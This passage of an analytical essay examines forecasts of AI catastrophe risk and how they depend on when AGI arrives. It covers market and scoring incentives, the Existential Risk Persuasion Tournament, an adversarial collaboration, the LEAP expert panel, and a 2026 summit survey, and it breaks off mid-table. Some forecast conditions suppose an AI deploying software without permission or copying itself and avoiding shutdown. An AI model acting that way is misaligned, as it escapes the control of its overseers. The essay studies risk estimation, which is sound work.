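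Waiting also distorts the price. Suppose Otto is certain that AGI is harmless and thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive by 2040. With YES at 45, he can buy NO for 55. He expects to get back 100 if AGI arrives by then and 55 if it doesn't, an average of 77.5. That is a return of about 2.5% a year over fourteen years. If he can make 5% a year on other markets, his 55 would grow to about 109 in that time, so he does better to bet there instead. He would bet against doom only if YES rose above about 66.

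Otto thinks the right price is zero but has no reason to correct a price of 45. Marta and others who worry about extinction have no reason to buy YES at any price if they plan to hold it to the end. A price can then stay almost anywhere below 66 for years because no one gains enough by correcting it. The traders' own estimates could be well below or above that price.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone writing for Manifold conceded that long-range markets can be inaccurate because it isn't worth locking up money for ten years, and mentioned loans as a possible solution. A reader proposed an exchange rate between present and future play money, so that a $100 bet on 2050 might tie up only $10 today. Another asked what payout could be worth as much as $50 now in a world that AI has destroyed, a problem that neither loans nor exchange rates can solve.

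### Scores without bets

Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money because its forecasters don't bet. They receive points from a scoring rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. The simplest rule would award points equal to the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, so a forecast of 80% would earn 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. That rule would reward exaggeration, because someone who believes an event is 80% likely would expect 0.68 points for forecasting 80% and 0.80 for forecasting 100%.

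A proper scoring rule is one under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the square of the error. If Marta reports a conditional risk of x, her penalty is x² if AGI arrives and there is no catastrophe, and (1 − x)² if there is one. Given that AGI arrives, she expects

0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)²

The expected penalty is lowest when x is 40%, her true belief. But if the catastrophe leaves nobody to calculate scores, the second term disappears, and the remaining term, 0.6x², is lowest when x is zero. Her expected penalty is then 0.096 if she reports her true belief and zero if she claims that AGI is perfectly safe. Forecasters can therefore have an incentive to understate the risk even without bets.

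Someone writing for Metaculus in the comments on Astral Codex Ten acknowledged that extinction creates biased incentives, and said the site encourages people to report their true beliefs on such questions. Most of them probably do, since the points are worth little. But the figures are then survey answers, much like Lifland's. The main advantage over an ordinary survey is that Metaculus uses its forecasters' track records to calculate its combined prediction. Those records come from questions with clear answers, such as whether Brent crude would pass $140 a barrel by May 2022. Nobody knows how far skill at those questions carries over to estimating the danger from AGI in 2060.

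### Only one period can count

Even if a platform could still score forecasts after a catastrophe, it could check very little of a risk curve. Platforms normally annul a conditional question when its condition fails, so the question affects no one's score. AGI can first arrive in only one period, so at most one of the five Metaculus questions can be scored. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance that AGI will first arrive in the 2060s therefore has almost no reason to think hard about that period.

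If AGI arrives in 2035 and all goes well, someone who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe for arrival in the 2030s would score better than someone who gave 28%, even though both thought a good outcome was more likely. Neither would learn whether the risk would have been lower in 2065. The slope of the curve compares the risk at different arrival dates, but only one of those dates can occur. In ordinary forecasting, people reduce the effect of luck by scoring hundreds of similar questions, but they can't do that for the first AGI because it will arrive only once.

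The first period, for example, ended on 31 December 2024. By most definitions AGI had not arrived, so the question should be annulled. A forecaster who gave 5% would then receive the same score as one who gave 95%. The 50% forecast was still displayed more than ten months after the period ended, but it does not apply to any arrival that can still happen.

The next period has also been shrinking. As in Lifland's poll, a forecast that someone entered in 2022 and never updated assumes more time to prepare than is now left. Metaculus would need to publish dated histories for each period to show how much of the 2025 reading came from three-year-old forecasts.

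Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that many of the questions behind important disagreements are long-range, conditional or hard to resolve, and gives "Will AI be misaligned?" as one example. A question about the risk from AGI in a particular decade has all three problems.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. Organisers ask two groups the same question without letting them confer, then pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. They can do this within weeks, whether or not AGI ever arrives or anyone survives it. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions.

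Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer, is meant to encourage them to look for the truth. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and reason well should try to find the number that hard work and good reasoning would produce. The method can be tested on questions with known answers by giving some people ordinary scores and others reciprocal ones, then comparing their accuracy. Equal accuracy would be good evidence that the reward makes people think carefully, but it would not show that careful thought leads to the truth about AGI, where nobody has had feedback and a whole profession could share a mistake.

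Reciprocal scoring also penalises forecasters who knowingly disagree with the group. If Marta believes the risk is 40% and expects the others to say 3%, her highest-scoring answer is 3%, even if she has excellent evidence that they lack. The slope of a risk curve is especially vulnerable to this problem. If all the members of a group privately think the arrival date makes no difference, but each has heard that most people consider early AGI more dangerous, they would all report that risk falls with later arrival dates and be rewarded for it.

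Some Manifold markets try to settle bets with later opinion instead. The market on AI researchers' median p(doom) after AGI had 17 traders, who gave a 69% chance that the median would be above 10% and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%. This market can pay out only if people are still alive, so it leaves out the worlds where catastrophe immediately follows AGI. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?* would settle much later. A commenter objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, since the experts would all know that humanity had survived.

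An organiser who uses reciprocal scoring can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for two numbers for each arrival date, their own estimate and their prediction of what the others will say. Only the prediction would be scored and could earn a reward, so Marta could report 40% as her own estimate without giving up her prize.

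## The follow-up survey to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them. In a survey afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to kill everyone if AGI had arrived, which none of the tournament's questions had covered.

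### The tournament's fixed-date medians

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 is almost thirteen times their estimate for 2050. An extinction by 2050 is also an extinction by 2100, so a consistent forecaster's estimate can never fall as the deadline gets later, whatever the shape of her risk curve. The higher estimate for 2100 therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters think late AGI is more dangerous. Dana's fixed-date estimate, for example, rose from 14% for 2065 to 16% for 2100 even though her risk curve sloped downward.

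Combining these medians with arrival odds doesn't show how risk changes with the arrival date either. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and the superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Between 2050 and 2100, their extinction estimate grows by 0.35 percentage points and their arrival odds by 54.3. Dividing the first increase by the second suggests a risk of 0.64% for AGI that arrives in those years. The same calculation for 2030 to 2050 gives 0.15%. But if AGI arrived in 2045 and took twenty years to cause an extinction, the calculation would wrongly attribute that extinction to AGI that arrived after 2050. The results could therefore look the same even if the risk didn't depend on the arrival date, as long as extinction followed arrival after a delay. The two sets of medians also come from different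 groups, because only about thirty superforecasters answered the Bostrom question.

### The survey's questions and answers

The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Unlike the tournament, it offered no rewards for good forecasts and involved no teamwork. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so some respondents may have known about it and others may not have.

Respondents considered two separate scenarios, first that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then that TAI had. The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transforms the world as profoundly. It counted TAI as having arisen if world output in some year was more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year, so recovery from a slump wouldn't count by itself.

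| Median estimate of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no supposition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who later took the survey. Leaving out the ten superforecasters who didn't take it lowers the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 0.225%, so a few people can make a large proportional difference to medians this small.

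The superforecasters' median rose more than fourfold, and the experts' threefold, when the survey asked them to suppose AGI by 2070. But the tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. Anyone who took the survey question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was 1%, the same as their median in the survey for a world with AGI by 2070. If they took the survey question literally, supposing AGI may have made no difference to their estimates.

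Most respondents had just spent months on questions about AI, and many probably assumed the survey was about extinction caused by AI. But the published medians don't show how much of the increase came from assuming AGI and how much from the broader wording.

Even when both groups assumed AGI, the experts' median estimate for 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. Their later forecasting records don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. The questions were short-range, and none tested forecasts of what would follow from AGI.

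### Implied and stated arrival odds

Suppose that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrived by 2070. Dividing a forecaster's unconditional estimate of extinction risk by her estimate conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 would then give her probability that AGI arrives by 2070. This works out to about 22% for the superforecasters (0.225% divided by 1%) and about 33% for the experts (2% divided by 6%).

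The survey also asked for arrival odds directly, and Hadshar reports the answers:

| | Implied odds | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070, superforecasters | 22% | 13% |
| AGI by 2070, AI experts | 33% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070, superforecasters | 22% | 3.8% |
| TAI by 2070, AI experts | 67% | 15% |

The implied odds are higher than the stated odds in every row. The simplest explanation is that some of the risk comes from AGI that arrives after 2070, or from AI that never reaches that level. Using the stated odds, AGI by 2070 contributes 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to the superforecasters' 0.225%, which leaves about 0.1 points for everything else. For the experts, it contributes 1.2 points out of 2.

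The mismatch is largest for TAI, where the stated odds account for only 0.04 points of the superforecasters' estimate. This makes sense if AI could kill everyone without first causing a year of 15% growth.

We can't tell from the 0.1 points left over how dangerous the superforecasters consider late AGI unless we also know how likely they think it is. If a forecaster's answers matched all the superforecasters' medians and she thought AI short of AGI was harmless, her remaining 0.095 points of risk (0.1 when rounded) would have to come from AGI that arrives between 2071 and 2099.

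| Her odds of AGI in 2071–2099 | Her risk if it arrives then | Compared with 1% for AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | Higher |
| 9.5% | 1.0% | The same |
| 40% | 0.24% | Lower |

All three rows are consistent with her survey answers. The survey had only one cutoff date for arrival, so it can't distinguish a rising curve from a flat or falling one. Her answers don't show whether she thinks AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2065, because "by 2070" includes both.

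### Why the ratios mislead

The mismatch between implied and stated odds could also arise if all the risk did come from AGI by 2070. Three invented forecasters, Greta, Luis and Noor, all believe that it does, and their answers are perfectly consistent:

| | Odds of AGI by 2070 | Risk if it arrives | Risk with no supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Luis | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
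| Noor | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

Dividing the median unconditional risk (0.2%) by the median conditional risk (1%) gives implied arrival odds of 20%, twice the stated median of 10%. But the 0.2% is Greta's answer and the 1% is Luis's, so the ratio doesn't represent any one respondent's arrival odds. To find out how much of the real mismatch comes from this, the institute would have to divide each respondent's unconditional estimate by their conditional one and publish the median of the results.

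Another problem is that people gave the first estimate by 31 October 2022, after months of discussion, and the second in a survey weeks or months later. If ChatGPT alarmed someone in between, the calculation would count her increased alarm as an effect of supposing AGI. The ratios of 22% and 33% are therefore best used as a rough check that the answers aren't wildly inconsistent.

### Thirty years or a hundred and thirty

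The survey is more informative about how the time after AGI arrives affects the estimates, because respondents gave the risk of extinction by both 2100 and 2200. If AGI arrived exactly in 2070, there would be 30 years until the first date and 130 until the second. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% for 2100 to 3% for 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

Two thirds of the risk that superforecasters estimate by 2200 comes after 2100, compared with one seventh for the experts. The experts' median is six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and just over twice theirs for 2200. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may be about how fast AI will develop. Some of the risk after 2100 could come from wars or pandemics, since the question didn't specify a cause.

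As with Femi's slow catastrophe, a fixed deadline could make a flat curve appear to fall. Suppose a superforecaster thinks the risk is 1% in the first 30 years after AGI and 3% in the first 130, regardless of when AGI arrives. Asked about extinction by 2200, she would say 3% if AGI arrives in 2070 and 1% if it arrives in 2170. An expert whose estimates matched the expert group's would say 7% and 6%. Any survey that compares early and late arrival under one deadline would therefore make the superforecasters' estimates appear to fall much more, proportionally, than the experts'.

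For TAI, the experts' median rose from 3% to 5% with the extra century. The experts rated a world with explosive growth as less dangerous than one with AGI, while the superforecasters gave the same answers for both.

### The adversarial collaboration

The institute studied the disagreement more closely in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

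Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of new political attention to AI, not the sceptics' arguments.

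Participants also considered what they would believe if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, much the same condition as TAI in the earlier survey. The concerned group's median risk was 26% with such growth and about 20% without it. The sceptics' medians were 0.5% and 0.1%. Although the concerned group's median was higher with explosive growth, six of its eleven members thought such growth would lower the risk, and the other five thought it would raise it. Among the sceptics, five thought it would raise the risk, two thought it would lower it and four saw no effect.

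Two concerned participants, whom the study calls Vincent and Stella, disagreed about whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk. Vincent put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and 14% without it, because he thought economically useful AI and world-ending AI had a lot in common. Stella put it at 1% with growth and 20% without. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she reasoned that explosive growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Another participant, Xander, pointed out that humanity would also have survived the year of growth.

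Stella's and Xander's reasoning may explain why the experts in the earlier survey gave a lower risk for TAI than for AGI. Defining arrival by economic growth can exclude scenarios where AI escapes control before the boom. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered this way, treating arrival as evidence about which scenario they were in. Stella's 1% is therefore no reason to think that causing faster growth would make AI safer.

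The growth question still compares "by 2070" with "not by 2070", which includes worlds where the boom never comes. Other questions supposed events by 2030 that would speed up or slow down AI:

| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned group's median risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without permission | 30% | 21% |
| A robot can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | 25% | 20% |
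| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 10% | 26% |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 9% | 22% |

The concerned group seems to think faster progress is more dangerous, though its answers also reflect other factors. An AI that deploys software without permission is alarming for reasons other than speed, and an enforced pause would show that governments can cooperate. Slower progress also reduces the chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100 at all. Xander gave a more direct estimate of the effect of timing. If evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, he would add ten percentage points to his 35% baseline "for shorter timelines".

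### The next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would do serious harm, which here included causing extinction, halving the human population or making average wellbeing very low.

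| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' medians add up to about 110%, so the rows can't all describe one typical sceptic. Even so, the concerned group placed nearly all its risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of theirs later.

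The sceptics expected a long gap between the arrival of capable AI and AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future. Their median date for that replacement was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics argued that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones, that some important tasks would still need people, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

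These forecasts are about when the harm would happen, not when AI would arrive. A sceptic who expects capable AI in 2080 and the greatest danger in 2400 may think the same AI would be more dangerous if it arrived in 2030. To find out, the institute would have to ask the same sceptic to estimate the risk over several centuries after each arrival date.

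## Expert panel forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a ninth set of questions (Wave 9) to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, requesting one forecast that assumed slow AI progress up to 2030 and another that assumed rapid progress. It also requested both forecasts for some smaller harms. The institute wanted to estimate how much danger rapid progress in the next few years would add.

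When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in 2025, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute counted 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves.

### What AI can do in each scenario

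The institute has used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in several surveys. Each describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise all three:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs autonomous labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or even days |
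| Software | Completes half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Completes almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Does the dishes as fast as a person and drives a taxi anywhere a person can | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

The version panelists read in 2025 describes the slow scenario in more detail. In it, AI can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and it can do an assistant's hour-long tasks as well as a competent human. But its novels need heavy rewriting, and nearly all real scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run labs. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it.

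All three scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Even in the rapid scenario, regulation or slow adoption could keep AI out of most workplaces. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The institute told respondents that AI might progress slowly in some areas and quickly in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall.

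### Criticism of the slow scenario

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario already describes "nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected less progress had no option to choose. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, well after the scenario's deadline.

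One of the panel's organisers replied that respondents had to pick the *best matching* scenario, so "slow" also covered any world with less progress. He said some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme outcomes, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. But he agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

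Bouchard is right that the slow scenario is well above no progress, though "AGI outright" is too strong for a system that rarely solves hard research problems and can't write a coherent novel. The organiser's reply works better for the original question than for Wave 9, because someone choosing between three scenarios can put a stagnant world under "slow". Wave 9 told forecasters to *suppose* slow progress, so they probably pictured the world described. If so, their forecasts leave out the worlds where AI stalls early, which most people would consider safer, and the difference in risk between rapid progress and stagnation is larger than the one the institute measured.

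The software part of the slow scenario had also become much less demanding by the time of Wave 9. In METR's tests, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete three-hour tasks with 80% success. Success rates usually fall gradually as tasks get longer, so AI may have been close to completing half of all day-long tasks, although paid freelance work is messier than a benchmark. A panelist assuming slow progress in June 2026 may therefore have had to imagine software abilities barely improving for four years while household robots arrived on schedule.

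### The forecasts

The table shows the median expert's forecasts under each scenario, from the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe counts only if the deaths occur within five years. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The cybercrime figures are the losses reported to the FBI each year.

| Median expert forecast | Slow | Rapid | Difference | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
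| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| AI's share of all catastrophe risk this century | about 30% | 67% | about 37 points | about 2.2 |
| Cybercrime losses, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $6 billion | 1.2 |
| Cybercrime losses, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion | 1.4 |
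| Cybercrime losses, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $24 billion | 1.5 |

The institute's headline finding is that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely. That figure compares two medians, and a group's median can change differently from most of its members' answers, as with Lena, Omar and Tess. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk more carefully. It divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk, then took the median.

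Judging by those shares, the extra risk under rapid progress seems to come almost entirely from AI. With rapid progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and causes other than AI account for about five points of that. With slow progress, if the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7% and other causes again contribute about five points. So experts don't seem to think that rapid AI progress would do much to prevent or cause other catastrophes.

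The gap between LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Without assuming a scenario, the tournament's AI experts gave medians of 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 for an AI catastrophe with the same death toll, close to LEAP's rapid forecasts. Its superforecasters gave 0.73% and 2.13%, close to LEAP's slow forecasts. But the two groups didn't necessarily disagree about how fast AI would progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, not about how soon it would exist. Disagreement about catastrophe risk may have the same source.

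Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. This question did not ask forecasters to assume a particular scenario for AI progress. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035.

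The smallest probabilities in the table are the least reliable. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as being struck by lightning. One of the panel's organisers considers this a problem with measuring low probabilities and says LEAP includes tests for it. The slow forecast for 2030 is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, and the ratio of 12.5 depends on it.

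*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, co-written by one of the panel's own advisers, raises a broader objection. The adviser thinks LEAP is extremely valuable, but the essay argues that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike most other forecasts, don't come from any validated model or method. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, but forecasters have no track record of predicting catastrophes of that size either. Dividing one unvalidated estimate by another does not make the result more reliable, although a forecaster who exaggerates the risk by the same factor in both scenarios could still get the ratio right.

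### A capability level is not an arrival date

Lifland's 2022 poll asked people to suppose that AGI arrives in a particular period. The LEAP scenarios instead fix what AI can do at the end of 2030 and leave the rest of the century open. After slow progress, AGI could arrive in 2033, in 2070 or never. The slow forecast is therefore an average over all those possibilities. In the earlier notation, for a catastrophe by year H,

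Risk by H, given slow = Σ p(t | slow) × q(t, H) + P(no AGI by H | slow) × P(catastrophe by H | no AGI by H, slow)

Here p(t | slow) is the chance that AGI arrives at t after slow progress to 2030, and q(t, H) is the risk of catastrophe by H if AGI arrives at t after such progress. Wave 9 gives the total on the left for three values of H, but it doesn't give any of the terms on the right.

The rapid scenario comes closer to specifying an arrival date for AGI, because AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks would be AGI by most definitions. But the scenario doesn't match the definition the panel used for its median forecast of AGI in 2050. Under that definition, AGI can cost up to five times as much as human labour and doesn't need robots, so it could arrive in a world that best fits the moderate scenario.

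"Rapid" progress also does not mean the explosive growth that some surveys use to define transformative AI. In the panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid. The median expert sees only a one-in-ten chance that growth will reach 10%, which is still well below the 15% threshold in the Persuasion Tournament's follow-up survey.

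### Vote shares that looked like probabilities

Combining the scenario forecasts into one overall risk estimate requires the probability of each scenario. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. These figures are the vote-share answers described earlier, in which experts predicted what share of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

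*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes three questions that the institute's report treated as one: how likely rapid progress is, how panelists would vote, and what percentage of them will choose "rapid" in 2030.

The organiser who replied to Bouchard initially defended the use of probabilities. He said the question relied on a later collective judgement to settle something with no objective answer, and that this allowed the institute to reward good forecasts. That defence works if panelists all agree in 2030. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 0% or 100%, and a forecaster's average expected share would equal her probability of rapid progress. It fails if they disagree. Someone who sees a 20% chance that every panelist chooses "rapid", and an 80% chance that only a tenth of them do, should predict an average share of 28%:

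(0.20 × 100%) + (0.80 × 10%) = 28%

By early December the institute had changed its report and public post to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". In their later study of the economy, Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, leaving 38.6% for slow progress.

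With that caution, the vote shares can serve as rough weights. They leave 49% for the moderate scenario. If its risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 lies somewhere between the slow forecast of 1% and the rapid forecast of 5%, the overall risk is between

(0.28 × 1%) + (0.49 × 1%) + (0.23 × 5%) = 1.9%

and

(0.28 × 1%) + (0.49 × 5%) + (0.23 × 5%) = 3.9%

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports compatible estimates from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Without assuming any particular scenario, the systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 5% by 2050 and less than 0.5% by 2030. The project could easily ask them about slow and rapid progress too, but they may not be good at such questions yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions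 than on ordinary ones.

### More dangerous progress, or more years of powerful AI

The higher forecasts under rapid progress could mean that experts think fast progress makes AI more dangerous. They could also mean that experts think powerful AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, but that rapid progress makes it more likely to come before the cutoff and gives it longer to do harm. Three invented forecasters, Ivo, Wanda and Zoe, all put the risk by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress:

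| | When AGI arrives after slow progress | How dangerous it is then | Risk by 2100 after slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | Certainly by mid-century | A fifth as dangerous as AGI in 2030 | 2% |
| Wanda | 20% chance by mid-century, otherwise not before 2100 | Almost exactly as dangerous as AGI in 2030 | 2% |
| Zoe | Certainly, in 2095 | Exactly as dangerous, but with only five years left before the cutoff | 2% |

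Zoe bases her 2% risk estimate on the panel's forecasts under rapid AI progress, which rise from 1% in 2030 to 5% in 2050. Linear interpolation gives 2% in 2035, five years after AGI arrives. Only Ivo thinks AGI would be safer if it arrived later, while Wanda and Zoe give the same risk whenever it arrives.

The forecasts for 2050 are some evidence against Zoe's view. Experts put the risk by then at 1% under slow progress, 45 years before AGI arrives in her account, so weaker AI would have to account for all of it. A delay of twenty years would match the 2050 forecast but not the one for 2100. If slow progress simply postponed everything by that long, the risk by 2050 would equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2030, which is also 1%. But the risk by 2100 would equal the rapid scenario's risk by 2080, which is about 8% on a straight line between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, whereas experts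 forecast 2%.

Wanda's view is harder to rule out. Slow progress to 2030 should lower the median expert's 80% chance of AGI before 2100, though a fall to 20% would be surprising. Yet the panel's health forecasts suggest that experts expect a world with slow progress to stay behind one with rapid progress for a very long time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the next wave, the median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. If AGI usually arrived by the 2050s in the slow case, we might expect medicine to have closed more of that gap. But better treatments could take decades to lengthen lives, so the gap is only weak support for Wanda's view.

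The panelists' written explanations are the best evidence for Ivo's view. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The explanations show that panelists considered speed dangerous in itself, but they don't show how much of the fivefold increase panelists attributed to it.

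The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 can't show how the arrival date of advanced AI affects risk. By then, the most powerful AI in the rapid-progress scenario has only just arrived, and the slow-progress scenario has nothing like it, so the forecasts mostly compare a world that has such AI with one that doesn't.

The cybercrime forecasts are a fairer test of the effect of speed because they estimate annual losses. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 accumulates over every year before the cutoff, so extra years of powerful AI can raise it, whereas losses in 2031 don't include those from 2030. The median expert still expects losses in 2031 to be 52% higher after rapid progress. But criminals would also have better AI that year, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of speed either.

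The cybercrime forecasts also show that panelists probably didn't treat the scenarios as pure changes in speed. Nearly half of 2026 had passed when they answered, yet the median expert's forecast for that year's losses was 24% higher under rapid progress by 2030. Faster progress in the remaining months could cause some of that difference. The rest would come from evidential supposition, with panelists treating rapid progress by 2030 as evidence that AI is already more useful to criminals than it seems.

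None of the Wave 9 forecasts combine a scenario with an arrival date and a fixed period afterwards. A pair of questions that did so would separate Ivo from the other two:

- "Suppose AI progress to 2030 is rapid and AGI first arrives in 2030. How likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2060?"
- "Suppose AI progress to 2030 is slow and AGI first arrives in 2060. How likely is an AI catastrophe between then and the end of 2090?"

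Ivo would give a much lower answer to the second question, while Wanda and Zoe would give about the same answer to both.

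## Correlations between people's timelines and their risk estimates

Researchers can also ask people when they expect AGI and, separately, how likely they think a catastrophe is, then check whether the answers are correlated. These data are easier to collect than risk curves because respondents don't have to imagine AGI arriving at a time they don't expect. But the correlation compares different people, so it can run in the opposite direction from every individual's risk curve, as with the invented forecasters Pia and Quentin.

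### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Attendees gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, and their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

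| | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
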